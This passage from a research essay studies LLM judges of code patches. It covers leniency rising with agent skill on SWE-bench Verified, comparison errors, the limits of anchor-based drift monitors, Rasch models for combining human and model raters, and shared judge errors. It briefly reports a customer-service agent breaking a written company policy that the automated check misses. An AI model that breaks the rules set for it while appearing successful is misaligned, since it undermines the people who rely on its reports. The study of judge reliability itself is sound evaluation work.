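Li collected 35 public submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. All used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal framework in which a language model works on a repository by running shell commands, so they differed mainly in the model and its settings. Li used each submission's patches for the same 250 issues and took the reference labels from the benchmark's tests. The agents solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues.

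Each judge received the repository's name, the issue and the patch, and answered whether the patch resolved the issue. It could not run the code and was not told which agent had written it. Li planned to use four judges, but an outage cut off Claude Opus 5.5 after 87.5% of the patches. The main results use the other three judges' verdicts on the 8,743 patches that all three graded. Before reading any verdicts, Li fixed a list of 20 version pairs to compare, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Li kept the plan in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the timing.

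| Judge | Median false acceptance | Range across agents | Median false rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

Chance can't explain ranges this wide. Even the best agent failed about 56 issues, so the standard error of its false acceptance rate is below 7 points. But issue difficulty might explain them, because a strong agent fails mostly on hard issues, and any patch for a hard issue may be difficult to judge.

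To allow for this, Li compared each failed patch only with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. Suppose ten agents fail an issue, and the judge accepts agent A's patch and three of the other nine. A's contrast on that issue is 100% minus 33%, or 67 points. An agent's average contrast over issues measures how leniently the judge treats that agent's failures.

This figure rose with the agent's success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.76 for GPT-5 mini, 0.83 for Gemini and 0.87 for GPT-6 Sol, averaging 0.82. (A value of 1 would mean both measures ranked the agents in the same order.) The judges accepted failed patches by the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those by the weaker half. Leaving out 271 empty patches, which every judge rejected, lowered the average correlation only to 0.78.

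The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but the increase was smaller. The Youden index, adjusted for the issue in the same way, therefore fell as agents improved, with an average correlation of −0.75. A shift in severity alone could produce this whole pattern, without any loss of discrimination in logits. A judge that accepts 90% of correct patches and 53% of wrong ones has an index of 0.37. If it becomes one logit more lenient, it accepts 96% and 75%, and the index drops to 0.21 because acceptance of correct patches had little room to rise.

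After seeing these results, Li repeated the analysis with eight configurations of OpenHands, another agent framework. The average correlation between success and leniency towards failed patches was 0.94, and only 4 of the 40,320 possible orderings of eight agents would give a correlation as strong. The correlation with the Youden index was −0.94. The gradient is therefore not specific to mini-SWE-agent. It is less certain that the gradient holds for other code, because Li reused the same issues and judges.

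### Convincing errors or faulty labels?

Some tests reject correct patches, and a capable agent probably writes more of these patches. In the task whose tests import get_annotation, for example, a strong agent might solve the issue but give the function another name, while a weak agent's patch might not work at all. Both patches fail the tests. A judge that accepts the first and rejects the second is right both times, but would appear more lenient towards the strong agent. Comparing patches for the same issue doesn't remove this problem.

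Such tests can be very common on tasks that agents rarely solve. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. The audit counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an actual alternative fix that a model rated as a reasonable reading of the issue. In the sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. When the missing requirement was added to the issue, the model solved the repaired tasks in about two more of eight attempts. People screened SWE-bench Verified more carefully, but OpenAI still found faults in most of the often-failed tasks it examined.

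Faulty tests might also explain why one of Li's predictions failed. In earlier data on agents that operate websites, judges accepted failures more often on tasks that other agents had solved, perhaps because those failures were near misses. Li predicted the same for code and found the opposite. False acceptance was 38 to 48 points lower, depending on the judge, on issues that all the other agents solved than on issues that none of them solved. If the tests for unsolved issues are often faulty, many of the accepted "failures" on those issues are correct patches. The cause may also be that patches for hard issues are hard to judge.

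Li used another model, GPT-5.5, to check the labels. Li gave it the official fix and the maintainers' tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disputed the labels of 41 (23.4%) of the 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted, so some of the false acceptances were probably correct. But it disputed strong agents' labels no more often than weak agents' (a correlation of −0.003). Adjusting every agent's error rates for the disputes lowered the correlations between success and false acceptance from 0.85–0.90 to 0.81–0.89. This check is fairly weak because it covers only five such patches per agent and GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li has prepared a review by two people but has no labels from them yet.

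Better evidence comes from mathematics, where the correct answer is rarely in doubt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and check each other's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, a difference in leniency of 2.3 logits. The two Qwen models are related, but nearly all the other judges showed the same trend. Weak models' wrong solutions more often contained surface errors, such as self-contradictions, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A strong coding agent's failed patch could likewise be tidy and handle every case but one.

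Faulty labels therefore probably inflate Li's false acceptance rates, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gradient.

Self-preference doesn't explain it either, because judges from OpenAI and Google showed the same gradient across agents built on many companies' models. Persuasive summaries don't explain it, because the judges saw only the patch. In a separate randomised experiment, Li added the agent's closing message to the prompt for some reviews. This changed false acceptance by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

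The judge's memory of the official fix is harder to rule out. Shen and colleagues found that Opus was more likely to accept a wrong patch when it could recall the official fix, and a strong agent's failed patch may look more like that fix. Style could also matter, since stronger agents are often newer and may write more professional-looking code whether or not it works. Skill is not the only influence, since Faros AI's rubric judge scored a weaker model's failed patches higher than a stronger model's.

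### What this does to the additive model

With reference labels, a facet model of this data could be

log-odds of a pass = θₜₕ − αⱼ − λₐ − γⱼₐ

Here θₜₕ depends only on the issue t and the label h, so all failed patches for an issue share one value. The judge's severity is αⱼ. The extra severity towards agent a that all judges share is λₐ, and γⱼₐ is the part specific to judge j. (*autopsych*, a program for Rasch analysis, splits the effect of belonging to a group of students in much the same way.) The additive model leaves out λₐ and γⱼₐ, so it predicts that a judge is equally likely to accept any two failed patches for the same issue, whichever agent wrote them.

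Li tested that prediction by shuffling each judge's verdicts among agents that had the same test result on the same issue. None of the 9,999 shuffles for any of the three judges produced differences between agents as large as the real ones. The incomplete data from Claude Opus 5.5 also contradicted the additive model.

For wrong patches, the difference of 21 to 26 points between the stronger and weaker halves of the agents is about as large as the difference between the strictest and most lenient of the three judges. Near the middle of the scale, 21 to 26 points is about one logit. The median false acceptance rates of GPT-6 Sol, the strictest judge, and GPT-5 mini, the most lenient, are also about one logit apart.

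Without reference labels, the problem would be almost impossible to detect. A wrong patch that all three judges thought was correct would get a high θ, and the interaction γⱼₐ captures only differences between judges. These judges largely favour the same agents, so most of the effect is in λₐ and would be mistaken for quality.

As a coding agent improves, the judge lets through a larger share of its wrong patches. This matters to a team deciding what to merge, even if the judge's severity hasn't changed. A Rasch researcher might argue, and may well be right, that severity is the same and strong agents' failed patches are better because they come closer to working.

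### The error in a comparison

Suppose a team replaces its coding agent and uses the judge to find out how much better the new version is. Let p be the share of an agent's patches that are correct, A the judge's acceptance rate on correct patches and F its false acceptance rate. The share of all patches that the judge accepts is

q = pA + (1 − p)F = F + Jp

where J = A − F is the Youden index. If A and F stay the same after the upgrade, the judged difference between the versions is J times the true difference, D. The judge then understates every change but, as long as J is positive, never gets its direction wrong.

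If A and F do change, the new version's acceptance rate moves by a further amount, δ. This is the rise in A times the new version's share of correct patches, plus the rise in F times its share of wrong ones. The judged difference is then JD + δ, with J taken from the old version. Subtracting the true difference gives the comparison error:

e = δ − (1 − J)D

An invented upgrade shows how this works:

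| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patches that are correct | 68% | 70% |
| Judge accepts correct patches | 90% | 93% |
| Judge accepts wrong patches | 50% | 63% |
| Judge accepts overall | 77.2% | 84.0% |

The true difference is 2 points and J is 0.4. δ is 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 13 = 6 points, so the comparison error is 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 points, and the judge's scores show a gain of 6.8 points instead of 2. If the new version were 2 points worse than the old one and δ were the same, the judge's scores would still show a gain of 5.2 points.

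For larger upgrades, the two parts of the error can cancel. With a true gain of 10 points and the same J and δ, the error is zero. This helps explain how Li's judges ranked the 35 agents well despite their errors. Their rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking by test results, so the judges ordered a random pair of agents the same way as the tests roughly 86% to 90% of the time.

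The formula for q also helps explain a finding that seems to contradict Li's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underrate stronger ones when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The inflation, q − p, equals F − (1 − J)p, which falls as p rises even if the error rates are constant. With F = 0.5 and J = 0.4, a judge overstates a success rate of 30% by 32 points and one of 80% by 2. A weak agent gives the judge more wrong patches to accept, so its overall score can be the most inflated even if each wrong patch is less likely to pass than a stronger agent's.

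### Twenty upgrades

Most real upgrades are small enough for δ to matter. Among Li's 20 version pairs, half the true differences were below 5 points. The tests showed a clear improvement in nine pairs and a clear decline in none. They were inconclusive for the other eleven.

Over the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judges overstated the change by 2.8 points on average. Li's estimate of the part due to changed error rates was larger, at 6.8 points. This estimate uses both versions' patches to calculate J, and it differed detectably from zero in 32 of the 60 combinations. In simulations of a judge whose errors don't depend on the agent, a detectable difference appeared about 1% of the time.

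In eight combinations, the judge's grades showed a statistically significant improvement where the tests were inconclusive. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, all three judges' grades rose by 10 to 16 points, while the test results rose by 4.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +8.9. When the settings and framework version changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test results fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's grades rose by 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 9.6. Some of the eight improvements may still be real, since the test results also rose in six of them, though not significantly.

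In another three combinations, the judge missed an improvement that the tests detected. No judge reported a significant change in the wrong direction. Overall, the judges' conclusions differed from the tests' in 18% of combinations, compared with 33% for simulated judges of the same accuracy whose errors don't depend on the agent. The simulated judges shrink every difference between agents, so they miss many real improvements. Leniency towards stronger agents partly offsets this shrinkage, but it also creates false confidence about small upgrades.

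The lack of reversals may be partly because none of the pairs got clearly worse. Li found one confident reversal among customer-service agents. On retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 9.0 points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured by whether the database ended up in the right state, but GPT-6 Sol judged GPT-4o 17.8 points better. Claude often sent the customer a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the company's policy forbids but the database check doesn't detect. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations.

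In this case the judge was stricter towards the agent with the higher success rate, so leniency doesn't always rise with skill. GPT-6 Sol's strictness had some justification under the written policy. The comparison was misleading because the judge's definition of success differed from the one behind the reference label, and because the two agents had different habits.

### Why fixed anchors miss it

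*Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) uses the repeated anchors described earlier to monitor a judge that scores chatbot answers and text summaries. The judge re-scores one of 200 human-graded anchors after every five new items. If the gap between its scores and the human grades drifts from its starting value, the monitor reports that the judge has changed. The monitor detected a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another.

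Yitao Li proves that only a change in the judge can cause a lasting shift in the anchor scores. Anchors therefore can't reveal leniency towards a new agent. In the invented upgrade, suppose that the anchors are wrong patches written by the old version. The judge accepts 50% of them both before and after the upgrade, but accepts 63% of the new version's wrong patches. In the facet model, the anchor scores depend on λₐ and γⱼₐ for the old agent, not on the values for the new one. The monitor also has an alarm for falling scores on new work, but it wouldn't be triggered here because those scores have gone up.

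Jiapeng Li's follow-up shows that anchors reveal little in practice. The judges re-scored 100 of the earlier patches alongside the new OpenHands patches, and 86% to 91% of the repeat verdicts matched the originals. Yet on the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the four stronger OpenHands configurations 18 to 28 percentage points more often than failed patches from the four weaker ones.

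Error rates measured on the old version also don't reflect any change in the grader's leniency, so using them to correct the new version's grades can make a comparison worse. To detect such a change, a team needs reference labels for the new version's own patches. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 50% to 63%, the team would need about 225 wrong patches from each version. If 30% of the new version's patches are wrong, the team would have to label about 750 to find that many.

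## Human and model raters in one measurement model

Developers can supply some of the missing labels by grading a sample of the patches themselves. A team then has human and model grades for the same code, and it can combine them in a facet model in three ways:

- Joint calibration fits one model to all the grades, so people and judges share a single estimate of each patch's quality.
- Anchored calibration fits the model to the human grades first. It fixes the patch qualities and criterion difficulties at those values, then estimates only the judges' severities and thresholds.
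- Separate calibration fits one model to the people and another to the judges, then compares the results.

The right choice depends on whether people and judges are measuring the same thing.

### What each calibration assumes

Suppose half the patches in a set are tidy but faulty and the other half are plain but correct. People pass 30% of the faulty patches and 70% of the correct ones. Model judges favour tidy code, and pass 70% of the faulty patches and 50% of the correct ones. The table shows the results, in logits, that each calibration would give for these invented figures.

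| Calibration | Lead of the correct patches over the faulty ones | Judges' severity relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.69 | – |
| Judges only | −0.85 | – |
| Joint, 2 people and 10 judges | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| Joint, 10 people and 10 judges | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Anchored to the people | 1.69 | −0.48 |

Joint calibration assumes that human and model raters all respond to the same quality. When that is false, the estimate is a compromise between the two groups that depends on how many raters each has. With two people and ten model judges, the faulty patches rank higher. Adding eight people who grade exactly like the first two reverses the order.

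Anchored calibration assumes that the human raters are right about the patches and that the model judges respond to the same differences between patches. It estimates that the judges are 0.48 logits more lenient than the humans. A judge with that severity would pass 41% of the faulty patches and 79% of the correct ones, but the real judges pass 70% of the faulty patches and 50% of the correct ones. The severity estimate is true on average, but this disagreement about which patches should pass appears only in the residuals.

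Separate calibration does not assume a shared quality, but it can't show whether judges are stricter than people, because severity averages zero within each panel. What a team can compare is the order and spacing of the patches. Random error lowers the correlation between the two sets of quality estimates, so the correlation without that error is approximately

r / √(R_H × R_J)

where r is the observed correlation and R_H and R_J are the reliabilities of the human and model estimates. A correlation of 0.5 could mean that people and judges value different things. If the human estimates have a reliability of only 0.4 and the judges' estimates 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.83, and most of the apparent difference is noise in the human grades.

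All three approaches also share the standard facet model's assumption that every rater is competent, which *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) identifies as a limitation of that model.

### Joint calibration of examiners and models

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, fitted a joint model to the scores of 120 short Mandarin texts. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two emails. Two certified examiners and ten language models gave every text an overall score from 0 to 6, plus scores for task completion, delivery and language use. The table gives the severities of the examiners and five of the language models.

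| Rater | Overall scores | Criterion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner 2 | −0.81 | −0.55 |
| Examiner 1 | −0.20 | −0.47 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.76 |

On the overall scores, the two examiners differed in severity by 0.61 logits. Two of the ten models fell between them, and the other eight were stricter than both. Six of those eight were within 0.61 logits of Examiner 1, the stricter examiner. On the criterion scores, the examiners almost agreed, and all ten models were stricter than both. Whether any model grades within the human range therefore depends on which scores a team analyses. Two examiners are too few to show whether people in general are more lenient than models.

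The raters were not fully independent. Examiner 1 had given the models scored examples and told them which criteria to put first. The models' weighted kappa, averaged over the four tasks, was 0.55 with Examiner 1 and 0.47 with Examiner 2. The difference may be due to Examiner 1's instruction or to Examiner 2's leniency, which lowers kappa. A team that compares model judges with developers should get its human grades from people who did not write the judges' prompt.

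On each of the four tasks, at least one model agreed more closely with one of the examiners than the examiners agreed with each other. This comparison favors the models, because it compares the best of 20 model-examiner pairings with a single pairing of examiners.

The examiners had the lowest infit on the overall scores, at 0.58 and 0.60, while three models exceeded 1.3. Jiao and colleagues suggest that the examiners may have shown some central tendency. Their low infit could also reflect the rest of the panel, because the Rasch model treats every rater as equally noisy. If several models on the panel are erratic, a steady examiner will look too predictable even without overusing the middle of the scale. In the journal version of the study, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) warn against using the results to rank models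 because the sample is so small.

How much severity varies can also depend on what the raters are judging. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) analysed the grades given to written answers from 187 science teachers who had watched three classroom videos. One question was about the students' ideas and another about how the teacher in the video responded to them. Three trained people, GPT-4 and an older scoring program trained on human grades each scored every answer 0 or 1.

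Rater severity had a standard deviation of 0.50 logits on the question about students' ideas and 2.52 logits on the question about the teacher's response, which left more to interpretation. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater on both questions, the older program was the strictest, and the three people were in between. Five raters are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but the increase is very large. If code behaves similarly, people and model judges may differ much more in severity when they grade readability than when they grade whether a patch meets a stated requirement.

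### Placing models on a human scale

In an anchored calibration, the human grades need correcting for severity before they can define the scale, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do for ratings of AI output. Sachdeva and Boudol started from a scale that others had already built this way, using 11,143 people's answers to ten questions about 50,070 social media comments. For most of their anchored analyses, they used 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people, so random error in the anchors was small.

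In this study, a rater with low severity calls more comments hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52), and so closer to the typical person.

A single severity value hid large differences between questions. All nine models were more likely to label a comment hate speech than their overall severity predicted, but most were less likely than predicted to label it dehumanizing or a call for violence or genocide. For one comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88% of both people and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models read the questions about severe content more literally. Developers and judges could likewise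 agree that a patch fails on unusual input but disagree about whether that makes it "incorrect".

Reversing the order of the questions also made most of the models less likely to call comments hateful. The change was statistically significant for the four least capable models, whose severity rose by 0.27 to 0.61 logits. The largest shift exceeds the difference in severity between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 under the normal order. Asking one question at a time left most models' severity about the same, but MiniMax M2.5's fell from −0.40 to −1.03. A comparison of people and model judges should therefore use the same order of criteria for everyone or randomise the order.

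Sachdeva and Boudol also built a separate scale from the nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916, but the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were further apart on it. A team that only needs a ranking could therefore use either scale, but a team that uses a cutoff, such as one above which it removes every comment, would need to adjust the cutoff when switching scales.

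### Agreement about quality but not about difficulty

People and models agreed much less about news summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits separate measurement models to the grades that eight people and 17 small open models (at most 14 billion parameters) gave 1,600 summaries. The two panels' quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. Their reliabilities were 0.86 and 0.95, so correcting for random error raises the correlation only to about 0.41. Limiting the panels to the three expert raters and the seven largest models made a bigger difference, giving a rank correlation of 0.69.

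The study also tests whether the two panels find the same summaries hard to grade. Its measure, residual hardness, is the average distance between the raters' scores and those the facet model predicts. Suppose the model predicts a score of 3.5 from each of three raters, who give a 2, a 3 and a 5. The distances are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the hardness is 1.17. A poor summary can have low hardness if every rater gives it the low score the model predicts.

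Hardness for people was almost unrelated to hardness for models, with a rank correlation of 0.09 across combinations of summary and criterion. Fitting both groups in one joint model raised the correlation only to 0.10, so calibrating them separately did not cause the mismatch. Random error may explain part of the mismatch, because each human value averages just eight distances. Comparing two halves of the human panel would show how high the correlation could be.

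The mismatch was clearest on consistency (whether the source article supports the summary's claims) and coherence (whether the summary is well organised). The table shows the share of summaries whose hardness was above the panel's own median across all criteria.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
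| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Checking a patch against an issue is more like judging consistency than judging coherence. If the pattern carries over to code, developers' time would be better used rating correctness than readability. That is uncertain, because these judges were small models that could not look anything up or run anything. Individual cases for human review are also hard to pick out. A classifier given the text of the article and summary scored 0.63 at finding cases that were easy for people but hard for models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

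### Studies closer to code

In *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, Shin, Li and colleagues fit a facet model to ratings of answers from CodeHelp, a tutor based on a language model. Two experts graded 249 of its exchanges with students in a C++ course. They marked whether each answer identified the student's mistake, located it, gave guidance, gave accurate guidance and suggested correct next steps. The experts barely differed in severity. Identifying and locating mistakes were the hardest criteria to satisfy, and accuracy and correct next steps were the easiest.

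The model has a feature that would be useful for grading patches:

log-odds that the answer meets criterion i = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ + γᵢvₙ

The model also has terms for the topic of the question. The variable vₙ is 1 if the student supplied enough information for a diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γᵢ is its effect on criterion i. These effects were modest and differed between criteria. For patches, vₙ could record whether the issue clearly states the behaviour that the tests require. The model could then estimate how much of a low correctness score comes from a vague issue instead of a bad patch.

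People have also graded model-written code directly. Song, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming*, had three models write programs for 207 tasks in SAS, a commercial statistics package. Nine people with SAS experience gave 18,630 scores. Three read the code, three checked the log from running it, and three graded the output. The average scores were 94% of the maximum for the code, 61% for execution and 52% for the output.

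Human raters who read GPT-3.5's programs alongside a correct solution gave them 4.68 out of 5 for using the right data and variable names, yet wrong names were a common reason the programs failed to run. Some other failures came from problems with the data files, which the raters could not have seen in the code. Even so, the mismatch between the high score and the naming failures suggests that people who only read code can be very lenient, so a judge that runs the code might look too strict by comparison.

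Song and colleagues conclude that their raters were highly consistent, because the variance between raters was 0.0014 and the residual variance was 2.80. This is weaker evidence than it appears. Their statistical model has terms for the language model, the criterion and the rater, but none for the individual program, so the residual variance includes all the real differences between good and bad programs. The tiny rater variance shows that raters who shared a set of criteria gave almost the same average score, but they could still have disagreed about which programs were good. Quality controllers had also reviewed the scores and resolved inconsistencies. Since no rater worked on more than one set of criteria, the design can't show whether the people who read code were more lenient than those who graded output.

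Only one study of code, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026), compares people and judges criterion by criterion. It uses about 500 pairs of model-written answers in each of three settings: completing code in an editor, editing code on instruction, and answering questions in a chat. A developer had chosen one answer from each pair. Thirteen judges also chose, and those that were language models saw each pair in both orders. Among pairs where a judge's choice did not depend on the order, the best judge matched the developer 68% of the time for completions, 56% for edits and 67% for chat.

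Other people did not always agree with the developer either. On 30 pairs per setting, the human annotators' majority choice matched the developer's 83% of the time for completions, 67% for edits and 70% for chat. These figures are rough, with standard errors of 7 to 9 points, but they suggest that much of the disagreement over edits and chat reflects taste that no judge could predict.

To explain the choices, Mittal and colleagues used a tool they call TRACE. A language model drafts criteria, which the tool merges with criteria written by people, and then records which answer in each pair satisfies each criterion better. A separate regression for the developers and for every judge estimates how strongly each criterion affects the choice:

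log-odds of choosing the second answer = Σ βⱼᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if the second answer is better on criterion i, −1 if the first is, and 0 if they are equal. The weight that rater j gives the criterion is βⱼᵢ. Across the three settings, eight weights differed significantly between developers and judges. For completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code did what was asked, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they rewarded explanations of the code more than developers did and details specific to the problem less.

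These weights are hard to compare between raters because inconsistent choices shrink all of a rater's weights together. Suppose developers and a judge both care twice as much about function as about clarity. If the judge's weights are 2 and 1 and the developers are half as consistent, the developers' weights will be about 1 and 0.5, and the judge will seem to overvalue both criteria. Inconsistency can't explain why judges overvalue one criterion and undervalue another, as they did for completions, but it can distort the size of every gap between the judges' weights and the developers'. Calculating the ratio of two weights within each group and comparing those ratios would avoid this problem.

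The criteria also describe what developers like, and a developer may choose a faulty completion because it is easy to fix. A judge that puts more weight on function might therefore predict correctness well even if it predicts preferences poorly.

None of these studies fits a single facet model to both human and language-model grades of model-written code. Shin and colleagues and Song and colleagues used only human raters, while Mittal and colleagues used both kinds of rater but analysed them separately. The joint and anchored studies included both kinds in one facet model but did not involve code.

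### How steady is the human anchor?

Anchoring to human grades makes sense only if those grades are reasonably reliable. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested this with 28 students, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, in seven groups of four. Every group graded 40 Java programs that beginners had written to simulate predators and prey. Each program got four letter grades. The table shows the average agreement within a group (Krippendorff's alpha) and how much a grader's mark changed when a program reappeared in a second batch.

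| Criterion | Agreement within a group | Average change on the repeated program |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | 1.8 grade steps |
| Code elegance | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| Readability | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| Documentation | 0.06 | 1.6 |

Four graders in the same group gave one program a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The program did everything required but opened three windows, one with no visible purpose. Two graders penalised this heavily, and the other two mostly overlooked it.

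A facet model could remove some of this disagreement, because alpha counts differences in severity between graders as disagreement. It can't remove the changes in grades on the repeated program, because the same person graded it both times. Of the 22 graders who did not notice the repeat, only one gave the same four grades again.

Alpha may also understate how much the graders agreed, because only about 10% of grades were below B− and alpha tends to be low when most grades are similar. Gwet's AC₂, a measure designed for this situation, averaged between 0.59 and 0.64. The graders broadly agreed that most programs were good but not on which were better, and an anchored scale depends on that order.

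If alpha is roughly the reliability ρ of a single grader, the average of R graders has a reliability of

Rρ / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

For correctness, four graders would reach a reliability of 0.53, and reaching 0.80 would take 15. For readability, reaching 0.80 would take 83. Experienced developers should do better than these graders, 21 of whom had never graded before. Messer and colleagues gave them a rubric but no training in applying it. Even so, a team should not assume that one reviewer's score from 1 to 5 is a usable anchor. On a five-point scale like the one in the earlier Rasch example, estimating a patch's quality with a standard error of 0.3 logits would take about 13 independent ratings.

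### An experiment that would fill the gap

Code offers something that essays and hateful comments do not. Tests can show whether the human scale or the judges' scale is closer to the truth, at least for correctness. One possible experiment would have people and judges grade the same patches under the same conditions:

| Part of the design | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Patches | 280: for each of 40 issues, one patch from each of six coding agents and one written by a person |
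| Judges | Six models from at least three companies, three of which also power one of the agents; each grades every patch twice |
| Developers | 12, with three grading each patch, so 70 patches each |
| Criteria | Correctness, readability, security and scope, each from 0 to 4, in random order |
| Overlap | Every two developers share about 13 patches |
| Repeats | Each developer grades seven patches again some weeks later |
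| Reference labels | Strengthened tests for all 280 patches, with two engineers checking the tests against the issue |

At 20 minutes a patch, the developers would need about 310 hours, including the repeats. They and the judges would get the same issue and repository, the same permission to run code and no information about who wrote the patch. The engineers should not see the grades while they check the labels. The issues should produce a good mix of correct and wrong patches, including wrong ones that pass the supplied tests.

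For developers, the analysis would use the ordinary facet model. For judges, it would add two terms:

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ − μᵢ − λₐ

Here μᵢ is the extra severity that all the judges share on criterion i, compared with the developers, and λₐ is the extra severity they share towards agent a. Both sets of terms average to zero, so αⱼ still represents each judge's overall severity. With developers on the panel, the model can estimate how much more the judges favour a skilled agent than the developers do. If the developers also favour that agent, only the reference labels will show it.

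A second version of the model would give each patch one quality for the developers and another for the judges, and estimate the correlation between them. If the correlation is close to 1, joint calibration is safe. If it is nearer to 0.4, as it was for the summaries, a joint quality estimate would mean little. The correlation should be estimated separately for each criterion, since developers and judges may agree about scope and disagree about readability.

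The experiment would provide more information about these six judges than about judges in general. If severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits among both developers and judges, about what Jiao and colleagues found for their ten models, the difference between the averages of 12 developers and six judges would have a standard error of at least 0.25 logits. The experiment would then detect a difference of 0.7 logits four times out of five. Detecting smaller differences between people and models in general would require more raters, since adding patches would hardly help.

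It would be most useful to fit the joint, anchored and separate versions without the reference labels, then check which version's quality estimates best predict those labels. If the judges' scale predicts correctness better than the developers' scale does, a judge that grades correctness more strictly than the developers may be right, and anchoring it to their grades would add error. No test can show which readability grades are right, so the developers' grades would have to remain the anchor for readability, and three graders per patch may be too few.

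## Errors that all the judges share

Many teams have a panel of judges but no reference labels and few human grades, so their only evidence that a verdict is right is that the judges agree on it. Agreement is good evidence if the judges make different mistakes, but a facet model can't detect mistakes that all the judges share.

### Two explanations for the same grades

Suppose that judges A, B and C all pass a patch. The table gives two invented explanations, in logits.

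| | Patch quality | Severity of A, B and C | Probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor patch, very lenient judges | −1 | −2.5, −2, −1.5 | 0.82, 0.73, 0.62 |
| Good patch, ordinary judges | 1 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.82, 0.73, 0.62 |

The second row adds 2 logits to the patch's quality and to every judge's severity, and the additions cancel. Severities are usually set to average zero, which selects the second row, so the model's estimate is that the patch is good. Grading more patches or adding more judges doesn't help, because the same 2 logits can be added to the new qualities and severities too.

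A shift that affects every patch equally at least leaves their order intact. Leniency towards particular patches does more damage:

log-odds of a pass = θₙ + sₙ − αⱼ

Here sₙ is the extra leniency that all the judges show towards patch n, for example because they all miss the case of a numeric password. The grades determine only the sum θₙ + sₙ, so the model's estimate of quality includes sₙ. The faulty patch rises in the ranking, and the fit statistics look fine because the judges agree.

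Shared mistakes also violate the assumption that judges err independently, which makes unanimous verdicts look more reliable than they are. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patches are correct, and three judges each pass 90% of the correct patches and 50% of the wrong ones. If the judges err independently, all three pass 583 correct patches and 25 wrong ones, so 4% of the unanimously passed patches are wrong. If the judges always give the same verdict, they pass 720 correct patches and 100 wrong ones, so 12% are wrong. Treating the three identical verdicts as independent also underestimates the standard error by a factor of about 1.7.

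Shen and colleagues found a real case after their main study, when they had all three Claude models review three more Django patches at each effort setting. All 27 reviews accepted the patch. One patch was correct, but the other two were wrong by the corrected labels. If the nine combinations of model and effort erred independently at the rates given earlier, all nine would accept a given wrong patch only 0.7% of the time. However, the judges all come from one family, and the two patches were not a random sample of wrong ones.

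Memory may be one cause of shared errors. Opus accepted 71% of wrong patches in reviews that seemed to rely on its memory of the official fix, compared with 46% in its other reviews. Harder patches could also explain that gap, and the researchers did not check the other two models. But any model trained on Django's public history could remember the same fixes.

### How many votes a panel is worth

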